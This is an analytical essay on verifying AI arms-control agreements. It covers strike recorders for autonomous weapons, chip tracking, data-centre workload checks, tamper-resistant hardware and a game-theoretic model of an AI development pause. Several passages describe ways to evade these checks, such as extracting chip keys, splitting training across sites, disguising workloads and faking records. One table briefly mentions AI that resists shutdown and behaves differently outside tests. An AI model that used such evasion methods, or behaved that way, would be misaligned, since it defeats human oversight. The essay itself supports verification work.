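An AI data centre is large, uses a lot of power and takes time to build. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places it between a missile silo and a biotechnology plant. Outsiders can find the building fairly easily, but the same chips may serve scientists, businesses, spies and generals. Counting the chips would therefore expose much less than checking what they are doing. Even a complete count would mainly help with limits on development, since an army can run a banned targeting program on very little hardware.

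For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting states' behaviour instead of their capabilities. Red lines around particular uses already do this. A rival could watch what a weapon does without entering the factory that made it, but it would learn of a breach only after the damage, if at all.

### Better tools for checking and spying

New technology does not always ease the trade-off. A satellite can photograph a military base whether or not a treaty exists, so cheaper satellites make agreements easier to check without creating a new danger. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that tools that require the other side's consent need "demonstrable control", a way to limit what they collect and to prove that they collected nothing else. Human inspectors don't fully meet this standard, because a host government can confiscate their notes but can't erase their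 memories.

AI makes this problem worse. An inspecting state might have to reveal its software to prove what the software could infer from an inspection, and even the state's own engineers may not fully understand how the software reaches its conclusions. AI can also help cheating states fake images. On balance, the article predicts that AI tools will make arms control agreements less likely, even though they would help analysts spot violations.

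Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare any AI training run above a certain size. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it. Data centres would report how they used their chips so that each side could check the other's declarations. An AI system could combine those reports with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases to estimate how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better software.

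These problems can make each other worse. A state that fears what its rival might infer will share less information. The rival then becomes less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access. Domestic critics use the remaining doubts to demand a stricter standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring and increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore leave less room for an agreement.

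A red line on targeting could set off the same cycle. Records proving that an officer approved every strike would also show how quickly an army finds targets and how many officers approve them.

No such agreement exists, so Daley's argument rests on reasoning and Cold War parallels. The cycle is not inevitable, because the 1987 missile treaty became possible when the United States scaled back its demands for access. But that treaty covered physical missiles, which a scanner could tell apart.

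### Three inspections or seven?

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington asked for seven inspections of suspicious sites a year. Nikita Khrushchev would allow three, and often said that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

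The United States had already greatly reduced the number of inspections it was asking for. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records a suggestion of 20 in 1960. Late in 1962, Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer of two to four, but the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten, in conversations held without an interpreter. President Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that he wasn't sure he fully understood why inspections caused the Soviet leader such difficulty.

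In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, pointed out that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in Kamchatka and the Kurile Islands, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested that the United States could accept three inspections a year for the whole Soviet Union and ask for two more in the Kuriles alone. He thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere, while giving the Soviet Union much less reason to fear spies.

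Daley argues that three and seven both reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither number came from the science. Better seismology may explain part of the fall from 20 to seven, but Wiesner's memorandum supports Daley, as it mentions that Washington had considered settling for five or six and that Khrushchev might be unable to go above three for internal political reasons.

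Technical doubts also helped opponents argue against the ban. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that the method was real but that nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents assumed it would work well, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and the consequences of getting caught.

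Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. In their view, sceptics at home can block a deal only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections revealed nothing beyond compliance, a government could agree to as many as the sceptics wanted. That would satisfy sceptics who sincerely worried about cheating, but those who opposed any deal would find another objection.

Their model also leaves room for political judgement. In the earlier example, a deal without inspections needed a 43% chance of detecting a failed attempt to arm, assuming that the new weapon would bring the cheat's total to 80 points. An adviser who put that total at 90 would require a 54% chance. Two advisers who disagreed about the total could not prove each other wrong if no army had used the AI weapon in a major war.

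In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. That month, American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests.

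## Could compliance be checked?

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided its hardest inspection problem by leaving out underground tests. Governments drafting red lines for AI could likewise prohibit only what outsiders can observe, but that would leave out some of the most dangerous uses. Software that picks a target, for example, leaves no trace comparable to the seismic waves that other countries can detect from a nuclear explosion.

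*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts checks by how much cooperation they need. A government can use its own satellites and spies with little or no help from the country it suspects, but inspectors need that country's permission. Other methods depend on rules about advanced chips. All of these could reveal something about a large data centre, but much less about a drone.

### Inspecting a weapon's software

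The most direct check on an autonomous weapon is to let inspectors search its program for any code that allows it to choose a target and fire without waiting for an operator. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that no such option exists. A drone that finds, tracks and ranks targets and then waits for a "go" signal already has nearly everything an autonomous weapon needs, so converting it could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even well-documented software is hard to interpret, and that a state could deliberately obscure or encrypt it.

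Passing an inspection also shows only that the drone complied on the day of the visit, because the army can install different software once the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre think software inspections will remain weak until states solve this problem, and they discuss two possible solutions.

One option is continuous monitoring, in which a device on each weapon alerts inspectors whenever the weapon's software changes, whether or not the change is forbidden. Armies are likely to update their weapons in a hurry just before a war, when an alert would frighten a rival most. In the earlier model of retaliation, the device would raise d, the chance of noticing a real breach, but also f, the chance that an innocent state sets off retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre say continuous monitoring would also need further technical advances and states willing to accept it permanently.

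The other solution is to build the permitted functions into hardware, for example by storing the program in memory that nobody can rewrite. An army that wanted to cheat would then have to replace a part in every drone, which takes longer than sending out an update and leaves evidence in warehouses. But an army that complied would also have to replace parts to fix a fault or respond to a new kind of jamming, so few armies at war would accept the restriction. Inspectors would still have to open some drones to check for the right part.

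A violation might be detectable before a state fields the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann expected that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which a government would struggle to hide. That is still plausible for a swarm designed to destroy warships, but much less so for small drones, since the reported Ukrainian test in 2024 involved only ten quadcopters.

### Banning what outsiders can see

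Governments could avoid arguments about software by limiting a weapon's size, range or payload. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, however simple the software. Several Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because it was too hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

Such a ban would be easier to check, since a photograph or a piece of wreckage could reveal a breach. But armies would have to give up far more. Russia and Ukraine would lose the piloted drones they rely on as well as the autonomous ones they are testing. Small drones are also easy to hide, and soldiers can arm civilian models.

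Limits on visible features suit larger weapons better. Jiang's proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles is an example, because satellite images may show a large uncrewed submarine in port. The images would not show whether it carried a nuclear warhead, but an inspector with a radiation detector might be able to tell. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty distinguished two outwardly identical missiles by the neutrons from their warheads. But inspectors would need to get close to the vehicle, and its owner could install a warhead after they left.

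Missing equipment can also be a clue. Gubrud notes that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a communications link is probably meant to operate autonomously. Ukrainian investigators reasoned similarly about the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. But an antenna proves very little, because a drone with a working radio may still choose its own targets. If a treaty banned drones without radios, a state could fit cheap radios and ignore them.

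Rules could also cover a weapon's behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how uncrewed warships should act near other vessels and how they should signal that they are about to use force. The crew of a nearby ship could see a violation without knowing anything about the software. Navies could adopt such rules now, and the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies is an obvious model.

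However, a breach of a behaviour rule goes undetected unless somebody witnesses it, and new software could change a ship's behaviour overnight. Behaviour rules also work poorly for a red line about who makes a decision, because a witness usually can't see who made it.

### Sealing the record of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann's solution is to stop trying to prove that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, and to ask the army for evidence that a person ordered each attack. The evidence would come from a tamper-resistant recorder that they call a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study. It would work as follows:

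1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands it received and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, the glass box turns this record into a short code called a hash and stores it with the time. If anyone later changes even one bit of the record, the hash no longer matches.
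3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes from the glass boxes, but the army keeps the full records.
5. After a suspicious strike, an international organisation can ask for the record. It checks that the hash matches and that the order came before the shot.

The hashes would be useless to a spy, and the army would open a full record only for an inquiry. This makes the transparency-security trade-off much milder than for software inspections. The scheme could also work despite some jamming. If an operator approves a strike on a tank and the drone loses its link for the last 500 metres, the drone has already received the approval.

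The records would expose an army that let software choose a target and invented a human decision afterwards. They might also show that a commander was approving a target every few seconds, but investigators would still have to decide whether that counted as human control. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) introduces a collection of realistic scenarios from the UN's disarmament research institute that might help them agree on how to judge such cases.

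A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. Software, rather than the operator, could have sent the recorded command, and convincing fake video is far easier to make now than it was in 2013. Another problem is that a drone that explodes on its target destroys the glass box it carries, leaving only the one on the console.

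Gubrud suggests adding random checks. Suppose an army carries out 2,000 drone strikes in a month, and software alone chose the target in 40 of them. If inspectors examine 100 strikes at random, they have about an 87% chance of picking at least one of the 40. But this works only if the army gives them a complete list of its strikes, and it would probably leave out the illegal ones. Inspectors would need reports from the places it attacked to find the missing strikes.

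Gubrud and Altmann called their design a conceptual sketch, although hashes and time stamps are standard tools. Governments have since moved a little in the same direction. The final report of the A Coruña summit recommended that armed forces document their decisions when they use automated weapons, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. An army's private records of these decisions would help its own lawyers, but a rival would have no reason to believe them unless someone outside the army held the hashes.

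### What can a rival learn about nuclear command?

A red line on nuclear decisions is harder to check because there is no strike to investigate until nuclear weapons have been used. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an adversary could tell whether a state was keeping limits on AI in nuclear command and control. The software runs on closed networks. A president might reject a program's advice, think carefully before following it or approve it without thinking, and the adversary would see only the resulting order.

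Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the state that made the promise. It could publish a declaration of which tasks it lets AI perform and who must authorise a launch. A false declaration would carry some risk, since a leaked document or a defector might contradict it. The state could also invite foreign officers to an exercise in which a warning system reports an attack and people check the report against the original sensor data. The visitors would learn that the procedure exists and the staff know how to follow it, but not whether they would follow it in a war.

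Rivals could share test results too. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments exchange the results of evaluations and of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. They could also run private exercises together to observe how a model behaves. This would reveal less about how a state built its model than handing over the model or its code would. It could also help after an accident, because a government that blamed a fault would be more believable if it had already disclosed that fault.

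Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that testers see only part of what a model can do. The state might also demonstrate a cautious model and install a different one. Even access to the right model would leave a large gap. Fujimoto and Benz say there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

Exchanges like these can survive very bad relations. Shoker and colleagues note that during its invasion of Ukraine, Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States under an arrangement from the Cold War. But the United States can check those reports against launches it detects itself, and it has no similar way to check a Russian statement about software.

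Around 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets, according to Tom Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026). A cautious nuclear state could begin the same way, testing inspections on an old or simulated command system before letting in any foreign inspectors.

Weak evidence of compliance may be enough for the narrow promise that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Most nuclear states have little to gain from breaking this promise, so a rival needs less proof than it would for a ban on a useful weapon. The rival would need much more proof from a government it suspected of wanting an automatic response.

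After a cyberattack, investigators can often study the intruder's code and the victim's logs, but these may not show whether a person approved the attack. A military could seal a copy of each order in advance, much as a glass box would. But to prove that a person ordered the attack, the government would have to admit carrying it out. Sealed orders would therefore do little to enforce Sisson's rule that only a human may start such an attack.

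### Finding the chips

Checks work better on large-scale AI development because it needs so much equipment. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, explains that efforts to detect misuse have focused on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. Satellites can find a large building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

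In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting at the factories. Tracking would also help catch a state that spread its equipment over many small buildings, none suspicious on its own.

The simplest way to keep track of chips is to send inspectors to data centres to count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments allowed it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready to use. But inspections take a lot of labour, and occasional visits leave long gaps. The most thorough audits, with surprise visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

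Chips could also report their location. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another device can't answer for it, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

The United States is already developing such checks to stop chip smuggling. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's tracking tool covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out AI computing to install it, and will also inspect chips at customers' sites. Nvidia has not given a start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *White House hails UAE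 company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026) reports that the Emirati AI company G42 has volunteered to develop cryptographic tracking and checks on who uses its American chips.

*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET at Georgetown University, finds that timed signals backed by physical inspections are the most practical way to check a chip's location. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Voltgrid News cites a CSET estimate that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, they could show that a chip had moved from Abu Dhabi to Shanghai, but not from a university to an air base across town.

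These programmes enforce American export rules, so they provide no check on the United States. China would hardly accept an American company's database as proof of American restraint. An agreement between the two would need a count of chips that both could trust and that included chips made in China.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must work out how the owner is using them. Scher and Thiergart examine how to verify that a data centre is not training a model larger than an agreement allows. The owner would keep a register of jobs, let inspectors check it and show that too little unexplained computing time remained for a forbidden training run.

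Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 AI chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 95% of that time. The remaining 360,000 chip-hours would be far too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But fourteen such data centres would have enough unexplained time between them. As methods improve for training one model across separate sites, inspectors will therefore have to watch smaller sites or accept more uncertainty.

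Inspectors could check the register by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. To protect the owner's secrets, they would do this in a data centre that both sides trusted, but no rivals have yet built one. Power meters could help show whether the chips did more work than the owner declared. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reliably identify the type of work, because a state could disguise it.

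They think limiting the connections between groups of chips is more promising. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection is enough to run a finished model and send out its answers, but not for the group to take part efficiently in a large distributed training run, in which chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, so this method reveals relatively little.

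Another approach is to record the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to do this at the connection between a group of computers and the outside world, without a processor that both sides must trust. The recordings would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner had used the chips, but inspectors would still need other methods to check that the declared work was correct and permitted.

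Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced state wants to break the agreement and may try to extract keys from chips, smuggle hardware or disguise a training run. They think most of their methods need years of research before they would work against such a state. They remain fairly hopeful because governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing more access, such as regular visits to data centres. Governments that fear inspectors may be reluctant to agree to this.

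### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose combining six verification methods because any single one may fail. They focus on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work followed the rules, that no undeclared work was taking place in known data centres, and that nobody had hidden other data centres or large collections of chips.

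| Layer | What it would observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Traces of what each chip has run | A hostile state may tamper with the chips, and older ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | It needs trusted computers for analysis and better ways to spot disguised work |
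| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that employees know about | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in their accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacked files | Other countries may not believe the results |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Several imperfect layers can also add up to a strong system. If each of the six had a 30% chance of catching a breach and their failures were unrelated, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one would catch it. In practice, some failures would probably be related. A government that built a secret data centre and staffed it with loyal officers could escape the network taps, the sensors and most whistleblowers at once.

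The three layers that rely on people could start first, because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that monitoring can cause harm by exposing secrets or concentrating power, and suggest limiting it to large projects.

People may be the best source of evidence on military red lines too, since an engineer who installs a forbidden targeting mode knows about it even if the drone's appearance doesn't reveal it. Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws to require soldiers and citizens to report violations. But only a few people in a drone unit may need to know about a violation, and a soldier who reports one to an international body in wartime may be charged with treason.

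### Chips that enforce the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious version of the first layer. The proposal puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work. It could also control which other chips the AI chip may connect to, or stop it from running a forbidden job. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

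Rivals would have to trust the extra processor, which is difficult because whoever designed or built it might have hidden a flaw in it. In *Part III* of their study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification. The device would compare the processors' outputs and lock down if they differed. Each bloc could then rely on its own processor without trusting the other's, though both would still have to trust the enclosure and the comparison mechanism.

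International staff would also watch the factories and test perhaps one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sampling would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one. That helps against a plan that needs many compromised devices, but a state might need only one to steal a powerful model, and the sampling would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

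Aarne and Petrie consider putting these processors in military drones to show, for example, that each drone needs a person's approval before it attacks. If the processor only reported on the drone, the drone's owner could stop the reports and break the rule at any time. A processor that enforced the rule would give a stronger guarantee, but soldiers might replace it with an ordinary chip when war began, and inspectors would have to examine the weapon closely to rule that out.

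Someone would also have to turn the red line into an instruction a machine could apply. Aarne and Petrie note that it may be hard for a chip to detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying packages or bombs. They call the military version quite speculative. Governments probably can't rely on it for the next few years.

### What had anyone tested by late 2026?

OpenMined, a non-profit, has already demonstrated some of the technology with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes the demonstration. The participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data to each other. The method relies on confidential computing, which uses hardware features to keep a computation secret from outsiders. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use it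 widely now.

Confidential computing was designed for business, though, and Harack would not rely on it to keep out the United States or China. To protect state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard. A state would register a hash of its data when it first ran a computation and later bring the data to the neutral site, where the hash would show that the data had not changed. Inspectors could then run their tests without seeing the data or revealing the tests to the state, which could otherwise train its model to pass them.

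Other trials are still under way. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the British company Amodo, describes its pilot system that reruns declared work, using network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and will publish both failures and successes. Both companies want to sell or promote verification tools, so the attackers' results will be more informative than the companies' descriptions.

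Interest in verification grew in 2026. In May, the *AViD Workshop 2026* brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Fortune reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules because none could credibly slow down alone.

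Milton, who runs Amodo and is asking for government support, estimates that the world has only about 15 full-time engineers working on these tools and has spent less than £15 million on them. If he is roughly right, the lack of finished technology reflects a shortage of money as much as the difficulty of the problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development could become about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements was, but most of that preparation has yet to happen.

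In the meantime, a strict agreement would have to be cruder. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is much easier to check that a data centre is switched off than to check that it is doing only permitted work, but its owners would lose the permitted work too.

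### Would compute limits work for military AI?

Monitoring compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, is useful when a forbidden activity needs a lot of it, but many battlefield systems need little. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia carried minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a technical review of ways to enforce AI agreements, covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors. Tracking those too would mean following much of the world's electronics.

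Training a drone's software may also be too small a job to notice. Suppose a model that recognises vehicles takes 1,000 chip-hours to train. The data centre with 360,000 unexplained chip-hours could have trained it 360 times, even though the inspectors had accounted for 95% of its work. An army can then copy the trained model to thousands of drones without using the data centre again.

Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting compute only for military AI. Governments would monitor the computing that armed forces use to develop AI and leave civilian projects alone, which would avoid many of the economic costs and privacy intrusions of a general limit. The proposal depends on an untested hypothesis that the amount of compute is more closely linked to particular risks in military systems than in AI generally. They want researchers to test this for autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic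 planning before anyone bases a treaty on it.

The link between compute and danger seems weakest for autonomous weapons, since a cheap drone with a small model can already cross a red line. It is more plausible for systems that plan operations or advise commanders, because these may use the largest language models. But even in these systems, more compute could improve safety, since a larger model might recognise a hospital that a smaller one would mistake for a barracks. A limit on compute might therefore make a system less capable without making civilians safer.

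Armed forces also get much of their AI from civilian companies. The Pentagon, for example, used Claude without having to train it. A limit on military computing would not cover a model that a company trained for civilian customers and an army then adapted. Governments could cover such models by monitoring the company too, but the proposal would then lose its main advantage, which is that it exempts civilian AI.

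A fixed limit would also weaken over time. Lamberth and Scharre report that between 2012 and 2021 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. At that rate, three years after governments set the limit, an army could stay within it and do what would originally have taken 16 times as much compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would need another negotiation.

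Military compute limits could still be a useful supplement. A sudden increase in computing power at a military command centre might be worth asking about, if the rival had agreed to report it, but it would not show whether people were still making the decisions. For red lines on particular uses, records of human decisions are more directly relevant, though they are easier to fake than a warehouse full of chips.

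### Which red lines could rivals check?

The evidence is best where a breach needs large equipment and worst where it needs only different software or a careless approval. The table includes a limit on training large models for comparison, although that limit restricts development rather than military use.

| Candidate red line | Best available evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Declarations, published procedures, observed exercises and shared test results | Outsiders can't see the software in use or how heavily leaders rely on its advice |
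| Nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles | Satellite images of large vehicles, and radiation measurements if the owner admits inspectors | The owner could hide vehicles or add warheads later |
| AI starting a cyberattack on nuclear command or vital infrastructure | Traces in the victim's network, intelligence and sealed orders | Traces may not show who approved the attack, and the attacker must admit it to prove that a person did |
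| Autonomous weapons that target people | Wreckage, captured drones, witnesses and defectors | The same drone can carry different software, and most evidence arrives after an attack |
| Strikes on targets that no person approved | Sealed records of human decisions | An army could fake a record, leave out a strike or treat approval as a formality |
| AI launching a major military operation | Sealed orders, intelligence and whistleblowers | A person may have signed a plan that software made |
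| AI that people can't shut down | Witnessed shutdown tests, incident reports and whistleblowers | A system may behave differently outside the test, or its owner may test a different version |
| Training AI models above an agreed size | Chip counts, data-centre inspections, reruns of declared work and staff interviews | A state could hide chips or spread the work over many sites, and most technical tools are unproven against a determined state |

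## What happens if a party cheats?

Much of the evidence that a state had broken a military red line would arrive after an attack. A rival could still punish that state, but might be unable to reverse what it had gained by cheating. American officials saw this problem in 1989, when they assessed how to verify the planned START nuclear treaty. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, they treated collecting information as a separate task from judging how much any cheating mattered and from having countermeasures ready in time.

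The response window is the time a state has to respond to another state's breach before the breach becomes decisive. Suppose a country secretly builds ten banned missiles a month and needs 100 to threaten its rival's arsenal. If the rival finds the factory after four months, it has six months left to respond. Now suppose the country owns 10,000 legal drones that wait for an operator's approval before they attack. A software update could remove the approval step from all of them overnight, and the rival might not find out until they attacked the next morning.

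The drones would still have to work, and untested software might send many of them after the wrong targets. A breach could therefore spread overnight without giving the cheater a decisive advantage right away. The danger is greatest where a single strike could decide a war, as a successful attack on nuclear command systems might.

### How long could a pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models the response window for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. In its scenario, two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop improving their best models for 36 months while they continue safety research. At the start, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and the rest from its own research.

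If the follower secretly resumes work, its progress slows as it nears the paused leader because there is less left to copy. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it was only six months behind. The leader has those 12 months to respond, provided it can restart its own work immediately.

The time a cheating country would need to catch up shrinks even while both countries comply, because they keep installing chips and their computing capacity doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later can therefore run faster. Catch-up time falls to 8.61 months for a programme that starts after one year and 5.74 months for one that starts after two, although the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

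Each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks the pause and its rival doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise alone won't hold. But if the rival discovers the breach in time, it restarts its own work and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32%.

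Monitoring has to provide that chance at a price both countries will pay. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a continuing breach, and w the length of the window in months. The chance of detection within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is about 0.383. Each country pays 27m for the monitoring and gains 1.5 from a mutual pause, so it will refuse any m above 1.5/27. Cooperation is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both limits:

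0.383/w ≤ m ≤ 1.5/27

The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months long, and it shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter a breach would outweigh the value of the pause to each country.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would accept the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
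| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause can't begin |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that it would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third, which raises the score for mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. A window of 5.44 months is then enough. The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring is also the point where the model stops applying, because so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

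Rivals that are more equal have less time to respond to cheating. A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches a paused leader, but one with strong research of its own doesn't. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it could close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. If the two countries' models were equally good, a secret advance would put the cheating country ahead at once, so an agreement could work only if a small lead did little harm. The pause could last until month 12.4 if a lead had to reach 12 months to be decisive, but it couldn't begin if six months were enough.

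Gan chose the scores and the monitoring cost without evidence of how governments value such things, so month 18.9 is not a forecast for any treaty. The model also leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspectors might learn. It treats the follower overtaking the paused leader as decisive, but in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first.

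Deterrence in this model also offers limited protection against a country that cheats anyway. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating a bad bet, but the cheater would still succeed 68% of the time. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either country would pay for would catch just under half of breaches in time. A government that feared an irrational rival, or had misjudged what its rival wanted, would probably find that unacceptable.

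The threat to restart the race must also be believable. The scores assume that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but in Gan's simulations of the same scenario the risk is 80%. A leader facing that risk would rather stay paused than respond to a breach by restarting. Racing would be safe enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring would cost too much. A very dangerous race gives both countries a strong reason to agree, but it can leave them without a credible punishment.

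### What carries over to weapons?

An army doesn't need a growing stock of data centres to break a ban on autonomous drones, so Gan's dates can't be used to predict how long such a ban would last. The shrinking window is more relevant. If an army with 10,000 legal drones buys 10,000 more each year, the same illegal update becomes more dangerous every year, even though the purchases break no rule. Negotiators might therefore need to limit the number of drones that could easily become autonomous, or review the ban as that number grew.

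The effect of a delayed response also applies to military AI. In Gan's example, taking two months to restart shortens the agreement's life by eight months. An army that had never tested an autonomous mode might need much longer than two months to respond in kind. An army with a tested version in storage could respond within days, but its rival might see that version as preparation for a breach.

Other parts of the model fit weapons poorly. Most battlefield weapons don't risk a catastrophe for both sides, so a ban on them is worth less to each side and would justify less monitoring. But breaking such a ban is also less likely to settle a war. An army that lost a hundred vehicles to illegal drones could usually still retaliate, whereas a government that had lost contact with its nuclear forces might not be able to.

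### Choosing a response

| Response | How soon it could work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Days, if the suspected state agrees | A guilty state can use the time to hide evidence |
| Suspending the same limit | Days, if the injured side has a tested system | Both sides lose the protection of the ban |
| Cutting off trade or chips | Months or years | It also hurts the exporter, and the cheat may have stockpiles |
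| Sabotage | Hours or days, after long preparation | The other side may treat it as an act of war |
| Withdrawal | Depends on the notice period | It usually ends inspections as well |

Closer inspection is the obvious first step when the evidence is weak. An innocent state can clear itself by letting inspectors in. A refusal is some evidence of cheating, although a government may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, as Saddam Hussein's did in Iraq.

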